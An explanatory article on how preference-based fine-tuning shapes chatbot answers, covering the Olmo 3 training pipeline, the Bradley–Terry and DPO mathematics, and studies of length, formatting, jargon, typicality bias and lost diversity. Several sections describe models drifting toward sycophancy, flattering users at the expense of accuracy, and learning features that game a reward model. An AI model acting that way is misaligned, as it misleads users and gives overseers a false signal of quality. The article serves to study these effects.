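# How preference-based fine-tuning affects the style, hedging and reliability of chatbot answers

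## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what can it change in an answer?

Preference-based fine-tuning, or preference tuning for short, trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a question is better. These judgements can come from people or other language models. Developers use preference tuning, along with other training, to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler version that is now common.

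Chatbot users often complain that answers all sound alike, that disclaimers bury simple points, or that everyone gets the same advice. Some also suspect that training on people's preferences makes answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. These complaints concern different properties of an answer, such as its style and its accuracy, and the same training could improve one while worsening another.

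### From base model to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of models along with the finished models, which makes the stages of training unusually easy to study. The smaller "Instruct" model, with 7 billion parameters, answers without first writing out a chain of reasoning.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. They trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources, including a large collection of academic papers. They then used another 100 billion tokens, richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. Most of a chatbot's information about the world comes from this training. A base model is still a poor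 assistant. Given a question about headaches, it may well continue with three more questions, like a page from a web forum.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In this case there were about 2.15 million, covering everyday chat, mathematics, programming, using software tools and handling unsafe requests. Other language models wrote many of these examples, and the developers replaced answers from the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The new model can therefore pick up an existing chatbot's style before anyone has compared two answers. The Instruct model's SFT also started from a sibling model, Olmo 3 Think, which had already been trained on about 2.27 million worked examples of reasoning.

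The preference stage used about 260,000 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and no person did the choosing. For many pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family, assuming the large model's answer would be better. For others, GPT-4.1 acted as an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person, and the worst answer in each batch became the rejected one. Both methods favoured long answers, so the developers capped the difference in length within the chat pairs at 100 tokens.

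The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model produces answers and a program checks them. It used 171,950 prompts: 64,000 mathematics problems, 20,000 programming tasks, 38,000 requests with checkable constraints and 49,950 items of general chat. A program can't check answers to the chat prompts, which made up nearly three in ten of the total, so an LLM judge scored those answers between 0 and 1.

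Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, preference tuning also improved accuracy. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 65.1 after SFT, 79.6 after preference tuning and 87.3 after the final stage. The gain from preference tuning was presumably large because the developers had chosen pairs in which one answer came from a much more capable model. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the score rose from 16.5 to 20.7 with preference tuning, then fell to 14.1 in the final stage.

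The order of the training stages isn't fixed either. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that puts RLHF last, after seven other stages, because a preference reward for open-ended answers is the easiest for a model to game. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes starting reinforcement learning directly from an SFT model and compares versions with and without DPO. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2 went straight from SFT to RLVR because a program could check the answer to every prompt used.

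This makes it risky to attribute a finished chatbot's behavior to preference tuning. A habit may come from SFT, and the same method can have different effects with different data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tracked Olmo 3 stage by stage and found that DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had already lost most of its variety during SFT.

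### From pairs of answers to a trained model

A preference label records only which answer won. To train on it, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of one answer beating the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. A gap of 3 would give A about 95 wins, and equal scores would give it 50. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give A about 73.

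In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model learns to produce these scores. It typically starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Real choices may not fit the formula. If most raters prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a warm one, and the warm one to the brief one, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove that training then finds the closest fit the formula allows. The reward model still gives each answer a definite score, which doesn't show that the preferences conflicted.

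The second half of RLHF trains the chatbot itself to write answers that score well, without straying too far from where it began. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The starting model is normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the answers the tuned model now gives. The number β sets how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which cancels a reward advantage of the same size.

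*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among the sorts of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. The choice of β therefore also affects how strongly a mild preference among raters shows up in the finished chatbot. Current practice varies. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty from their reinforcement learning and report that this did not lead to over-optimisation.

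DPO has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't need a separate reward model. That objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this formula for the reward. An answer's reward is then β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the question. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so that term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other.

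The resulting rule needs only pairs of answers. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the model most on pairs that it currently ranks in the wrong order. However, the rule is equivalent to RLHF only in the ideal solution. In the original outline, both answers in a pair come from the starting model, whereas many of the Olmo 3 pairs contain text by other models, so the two methods can produce different results in practice.

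### What a single label mixes together

None of these formulas includes the rater's reason for a choice. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who marked an answer down as "a little snarky" and dismissive because it had told the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only the label might have concluded that the rater wanted more detail.

People can prefer one answer to another for many reasons. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people each considered 20 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors vote between two chatbot replies. A list of 21 kinds of preference covered more than 90% of their choices, but ordinary training data would record only which answer each person chose, without the reason.

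Factual correctness is one of several traits associated with winning human votes. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which answer in each arena pair showed more of a given trait, then measured how well those marks agreed with the human votes. On their scale, 0 means no useful agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Structured layout scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Answers that were more concise (−0.09) or more open about limits or uncertainty (−0.05) tended to lose. These traits often occur together, so the correlations cannot establish which one led people to prefer an answer.

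Layout seems to matter independently of length. Movva, Milli and colleagues found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate on LMArena by 19 points, with length held constant and questions that have an objectively correct answer excluded. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. Preferences in other datasets differ from those on LMArena and from one another. Reddit users reward jokes and informality, while the raters behind HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations, mark them down, so a developer who pools such datasets trains a model on conflicting preferences.

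People's ratings may also give too little weight to factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people mark specific errors in 900 texts and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered a text's rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The models date from 2023 and the raters scored texts instead of choosing between pairs, but the likely cause still applies, since checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal.

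An answer that suits one person may not suit another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement among raters to personal taste and to different views on when headings and lists are appropriate and whether a refusal was justified. On LMArena, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers, so the vote partly reflects how well each answer suits that person. GPT-4.1, which judged pairs of answers for Olmo 3, had only the conversation to go on. The reward model's score likewise depends only on the question and the answer, so a given answer gets the same score for two people who type the same words in different situations.

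### The properties to keep apart

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote plain answers about the benefits of exercise to be wordier, more list-like, heavier with jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The same changes can be made to an answer to "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?", a question many people ask chatbots. (Paracetamol is called acetaminophen in the United States.) The correct answer is yes for most adults at the usual doses.

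| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| True and plain | "Yes. Most adults can take both together at the doses on the packets." |
| True but padded | "Great question! Managing pain well is important. Ibuprofen and paracetamol are both popular choices. Most adults can take both together at the doses on the packets. In short, the two can be combined!" |
| True but uselessly generic | "Medicines affect people differently. Whether a combination is right depends on many individual factors." |
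| False and fluent | "No. Ibuprofen blocks the action of paracetamol, so you need to leave six hours between them." |
| False but suitably hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think you may need to leave six hours between them." |

The plain and padded answers make the same claim about safety but differ in *style*, which covers wording, tone, length and layout. Style becomes *formulaic* when the same habits recur across many different questions, or when one question, asked repeatedly, gets nearly the same answer each time. Flattery such as "Great question!" is harmless padding here, but agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy is *sycophancy*.

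An *epistemic hedge*, such as "I'm not sure, but I think", signals how likely a claim is to be true. A *protective caveat*, such as "I am not a doctor and this is not medical advice", guards against misuse or blame, and it fits a true answer as easily as a false one. A model that drops its protective caveats has not become more certain, so a count of cautious phrases that combines the two will mislead.

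*Context-flattening* means giving one generic answer where different askers need different ones, or dropping the qualifications that tie a claim to its setting. It is a working label, not an established measure. Suppose someone asking about ibuprofen mentions a stomach ulcer. Ibuprofen can make an ulcer bleed, so a plain "yes" is poor advice for her, although it remains true of most adults. A generic answer that doesn't say which factors matter also fails her. A warning that people with ulcers should avoid ibuprofen changes what she should do, so it is not a protective caveat. Leaving out "most adults" would also make a true statement false.

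*Factual accuracy* is the share of checkable claims in an answer that are true. The generic answer gets a perfect score even though it claims little, so accuracy needs to be considered together with how much an answer claims. *Abstention* is the extreme case of claiming little, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

The two false answers give the same bad advice about waiting six hours, but the hedged one invites less trust. Whether its doubt is well placed depends on *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated. The hedge in the ibuprofen answer seems appropriate because the claim is wrong, but a model that added "I'm not sure" to every claim, true or false, would produce the same sentence.

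## How does a mild preference among raters become a strong habit in a model?

A mild preference becomes a strong habit in two steps. First, the reward model learns to give extra points to an easily recognised feature, such as a bulleted list, because it appeared more often in the answers raters chose. Training then pushes the chatbot toward high scores, so it produces the feature much more often than the raters' choices would suggest. The reward model can inaccurately reflect people's preferences, but even when it is accurate, the second step can make the chatbot use the feature almost every time.

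### How a reward model picks up a shortcut

Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in one feature and as little else as possible, to separate a liking for lists from a liking for what the answers say. The five features were length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to show more of one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

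Each feature was tested on 100 questions. For length, structure and jargon, these were ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions voiced an opinion, and the vagueness questions were research questions about language technology. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Reward models and LLM judges, given the same pairs, chose the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases and differed from the human majority in about 40%.

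Reward models favored padding and jargon much more than people did. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between each feature and winning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On the whole, people slightly disliked these features, while the reward model clearly tended to score answers higher when they had them.

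The training data partly explains this. All four reward models in the experiment learned from the same collection of preference pairs, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. These imbalances are modest, but a reward model can learn to treat structure and jargon as signs of a better answer.

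AI models did most of the rating behind those figures. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that an older reward model called ArmoRM labelled about 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and people labelled 17%. Training on such labels can pass one model's preferences to the next without anyone having chosen them.

In a controlled experiment, a small amount of biased data gave a reward model a strong preference for lists and bold type. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed answers with lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that were identical except for list formatting, the model scored the list higher 51% of the time, or close to half. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the list scored higher 71.5% of the time,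 and at 0.7% it did so 77.5% of the time. For bold type, making 0.7% of the data biased pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

A likely reason is that a reward model learns to detect format more easily than quality. Most preference pairs give it little to learn from, so a feature that is easy to detect and predicts the winner slightly better than chance can determine much of the score.

### How optimization multiplies the odds

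The second step follows from the RLHF objective, in which β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single question, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) the tuned model's. The objective is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers. The best solution, which DPO also uses, is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

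Here Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To check that no other model does better, rearrange the formula to give r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. The best possible model is therefore π\*, the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β).

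Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same question. If answer A scores higher than answer B by some gap, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), which becomes very large when β is small.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the 65.5% win rate for structured answers corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. Suppose, as an example, that lists account for the whole gap, that nothing else affects the reward, and that the starting model writes lists in 30% of its answers.

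| β | Odds of a list multiplied by | Share of answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 61% |
| 0.1 | about 610 | over 99% |

With β at 1, a model that began with lists in half its answers would end up using them 65.5% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose them. With a smaller β, it would use lists more often than that. At β = 0.1, it would almost never write a plain answer, though the raters chose one about a third of the time.

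Values of β this small are common. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and began at 0.01 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used 0.02 in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They also point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it, so a given β means little unless you know how widely the rewards are spread.

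The example makes two strong assumptions. One is that the 65.5% reflects a liking for structure, but the structured answers may have been better in other ways. There is some reason to suspect this. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested ArmoRM, which produced most of the Skywork labels, it scored an answer with list formatting higher than the same answer without it only 50.5% of the time. About half of the pairs it labelled were mathematics problems, where numbered steps may go with a more complete solution. Yet reward models trained on these labels scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time when structure was nearly the only difference. They may have learned to reward structure because it accompanied better content in the training data.

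The other assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops short of it, but the direction of the change still matches the formula. In *From Lists to Emojis*, DPO increased both lists and bold type in a model that already used them heavily, even when the reward model's training data contained neither. Methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers had a larger effect. One such model, trained on 20,000 pairs, had about as strong a formatting habit as a model trained once on 60,000.

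In practice answers with lists also differ in other ways, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that allows for this. They developed it to study sycophancy, but it holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ is the average among answers without the feature.

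The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always or almost never shows the feature. Preference tuning can therefore amplify a habit most when the starting model already shows it some of the time, often because it learned the habit during SFT.

The averages of exp(r/β) also give great weight to rare, very high scores, so a reward model that looks unbiased on average can still push a chatbot toward a habit. Suppose plain answers always score 0.5, while answers with lists score 0 in 90% of cases and 3 in the other 10%, for a lower average of 0.3. With β at 10, a model that used lists in 30% of its answers before fine-tuning would use them very slightly less afterward. With β at 1, it would use them in 43%, because the few high-scoring answers with lists outweigh the rest.

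### Length, the first well-studied case

Researchers first studied this process closely in the case of answer length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced most of the increase in length under RLHF to the reward models. The increase was already well known, but many had treated it as a side effect of the algorithm. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack), and artificial preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

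| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer won, in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In the WebGPT comparisons, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and answers more than doubled in length during training. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT those rewards hardly rose, so about 98% of the total gain in reward came from longer answers.

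In one study, reward models stayed close to undecided on most pairs of answers during training. They became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer. The models had learned to favor length from a minority of easy examples and then applied that rule too widely.

In another test, they replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than training with the length formula did, but won only 48% of the time. Training for length had apparently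 also made the answers more descriptive.

Balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the chatbot's answers became shorter than the SFT model's and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF. A reward model can learn something other than length if the data contains another pattern it can learn.

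These models were small by today's standards, and developers now often control for length, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. But the weakness remains. The reward models that preferred padded answers nearly twice as often as people did were trained on 2024 data.

### A liking for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that repetitive answers are caused by typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour text that is familiar and easy to predict. This bias is less obvious than a preference for a certain length or layout. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge statements that are easy to process as more truthful.

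A base model's probabilities can measure typicality. The researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers that responded to the same question and had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. They then used two large base models to calculate how predictable each answer was, averaged over its tokens.

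The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictability gap between two answers multiplied the more predictable answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 with one base model and 1.47 with the other. In a wider check on four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

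This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with predictability, but weaker evidence that they reward predictability itself. Clear, well-organised writing may also be easier to predict, and answers rated equally correct can still differ in clarity and organisation.

If the bias is real, its effect on the tuned model follows from the same formula as before. *Verbalized Sampling* splits the reward into the answer's true value and a bonus for typicality:

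r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Putting this into π\* gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Suppose a user asks for a joke about coffee and the model knows many that are equally good. Their true values are the same, so only the first factor matters, and the bonus breaks the tie in favour of the joke that the model was already most likely to tell. If α/β is 2, the exponent is 3, and a joke that was twice as probable as another becomes eight times as probable. If α/β is 10, it becomes about 2,000 times as probable.

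The study estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, but those values can't be used directly in this formula because they apply to average predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Collecting more preferences of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce what the raters liked. But a loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, a model's answers can also be more varied than the human-written text they should match.

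### When people share the model's preference

Some of these habits begin with what people want. In the rewriting experiment, people preferred the more structured answer about as often as the reward models did, and people and models disagreed on only about one pair in eight. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 shared the arena voters' preference for length, lists and bold type, usually more strongly. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

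People on Chatbot Arena tend to vote for longer answers, but they rejected most of the answers that had been padded by rewriting. This is probably because longer answers from real chatbots often contain more information, while the padded ones only used more words. If a reward model learns from the arena votes that longer answers are better, that rule will fail once a chatbot learns to add words without adding information.

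The reward model mostly scores structure correctly, and the problem comes from how optimization uses those scores. Most people may prefer a list to plain prose when they see the two side by side, but that doesn't mean they want lists in nearly every answer, including a reply to someone who has just described a bereavement. Optimization also works against features that raters mildly dislike, such as epistemic hedges, which tended to lose votes on the arena.

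Similar overall rates can also be misleading. The reward models preferred flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the individual pairs. They often scored the flattering answer higher where most people preferred the other one, and vice versa.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' attempt to repair the reward models shows why it matters which preferences people share. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer. For instance, a new pair might contain a plain chosen answer and a rejected one full of jargon. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they also included some ordinary examples.

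Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval ranging from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but they make sense because the new pairs taught the models to mark down features they had not been overrating. For structure, this moved the models away from what people wanted.

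The experiment covered only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length during training shortened the model's answers but made it overconfident, so a correction that works in the reward model can still cause a new problem in the chatbot.

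## Does preference tuning make answers formulaic?

Tuned chatbots are more formulaic than base models in two ways. They repeat certain grammatical patterns and words across very different subjects, and they give answers with much the same meaning when asked the same question repeatedly. Preference tuning contributes to this, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weaker than many people suppose. In the model family that researchers have followed most closely, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often removed more variety than preference tuning did.

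### Grammar and vocabulary

Most studies of writing habits compare a base model with the finished assistant built from it. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) started with 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. They tested base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which have no public base version.

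The team counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The base models used them at roughly human rates, while the tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose. The tuned models used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses, as in "she crossed the room, smiling at the guests", two to five times as often. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

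The differences in vocabulary were even larger. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The model used such words even in news and academic writing, where they are more noticeable than in a novel, although it had 500 words in the right style to imitate.

The Llama comparison is good evidence that tuning changed the style, because each pair of models started from the same base. It can't show which stage was responsible, because the Instruct versions went through both SFT and preference tuning, and Reinhart and colleagues note that developers don't publish enough about the process to separate the two. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* also reports less varied grammar and vocabulary in tuned models' news writing, but it compares them with older untuned models, so the effects of age and tuning are hard to separate.

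Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to link chatbots' overused words to the people who rate their answers. They first had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with about 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

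Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these overused words. From hundreds of machine-written versions of each abstract, they chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of the words and the other few. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so they recruited 400 people there, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. In the 4,039 ratings that passed their checks, raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

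This is weak evidence that raters are to blame. The result is statistically significant if every rating is treated as independent. But Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its figures imply a range of about 49% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. "Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, may even have put people off. The word-rich version won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

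The preference for these words also seems too small to explain how much more common they became. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, optimization would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by about 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. A smaller β or a reward model that exaggerated the preference could produce a larger increase, but so could SFT examples full of these words.

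Stories written by chatbots give a more direct clue to the role of preference data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. Eleven words turned up in 88.3% of them, including lighthouse, the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and jobs such as clockmaker and librarian. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that base models learn from, but they occur in preference data that all the developers probably used. Such stories are rare in post-training data as a whole, so a small dataset may have had a very large effect. Testing that would require training a model with and without those examples.

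### Layout, dashes and "not X but Y"

The evidence on layout is mixed. *From Lists to Emojis* found that DPO increased lists and bold type, but *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) found the opposite in Llama 3.1. On ten essay topics, the base model produced 28 headings, lists and other pieces of Markdown, the plain-text code that chatbots use for layout, while the Instruct version produced five. The base model also used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the Instruct version used none in about 9,200.

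Freeburg argues that models learn from web pages written in Markdown to use dashes as dividers, and that raters then reward dash-heavy prose because it seems precise and well organised. The study didn't measure the training data or anyone's ratings. It counted em dashes in essays from twelve tuned models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, the newer GPT-5.4 used 1.4, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. Developers' choices clearly matter, but preference tuning is only one of them, and in the only direct comparison with a base model, tuning reduced the use of em dashes.

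Another well-known habit of chatbots is to deny one description and replace it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In classical rhetoric, correcting oneself this way is called epanorthosis. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted such phrases in texts by people and by three Claude models of different sizes.

| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words |
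|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

In speeches, the models used the figure about twice as often as people did, but in informal answers they used it about a sixth as often. Neither difference would stay significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches were old, by Lincoln, Jefferson and others, so the difference in speeches may partly reflect changes in rhetorical fashion.

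The detector may also overcount these phrases in human text. In a check of a related detector for Italian, 82% of the phrases it flagged in machine-written text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English detector makes similar mistakes, the human rates in the table are too high. The overuse in speeches would then be larger than it looks, and the apparent underuse in informal answers could be a result of miscounting.

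Boggia thinks preference tuning is probably the decisive cause of this rhetorical figure, because raters like confident phrasing, but the study had no raters and no base model for comparison. A small side experiment, which tried to train an open model to stop using the figure in Italian, suggests that example answers can control it at least as strongly as preferences. Preference tuning with DPO on 570 pairs slightly increased the figure's frequency, from 60 to 69 per 10,000 words, while supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut it from 75 to under 2.

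### One question asked sixteen times

"Formulaic" can also mean that a model gives similar answers each time it is asked the same question. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF made such answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone did.

Karouzos and colleagues asked where in training answers lose their variety. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times with the same sampling settings.

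To measure how much the answers differed in meaning, the team used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. You can picture the list as an arrow, with texts of similar meaning getting arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance:

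distance(A, B) = 1 − cos(angle between A and B)

The diversity score is the average distance between two answers, taken over all 120 pairs that can be made from sixteen answers. If every answer means the same thing, the score is zero. Across the tasks, the base model scored 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11.

Karouzos and colleagues then divided up the loss by training stage. The changes below are percentages of the base model's score.

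| Training line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL applied directly to the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss occurred before preference tuning began. Its SFT data consisted of worked reasoning from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source is the likely reason.

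The Instruct line's SFT stage began with the Think line's SFT model, whose diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's. Training on examples from a wider range of sources raised it to 62%, so SFT can also restore variety.

DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. Human raters' liking for familiar text, known as typicality bias, can't be the direct cause, because no person chose between the answers in Olmo 3's preference pairs. But the models involved may have picked up a similar bias from earlier human ratings.

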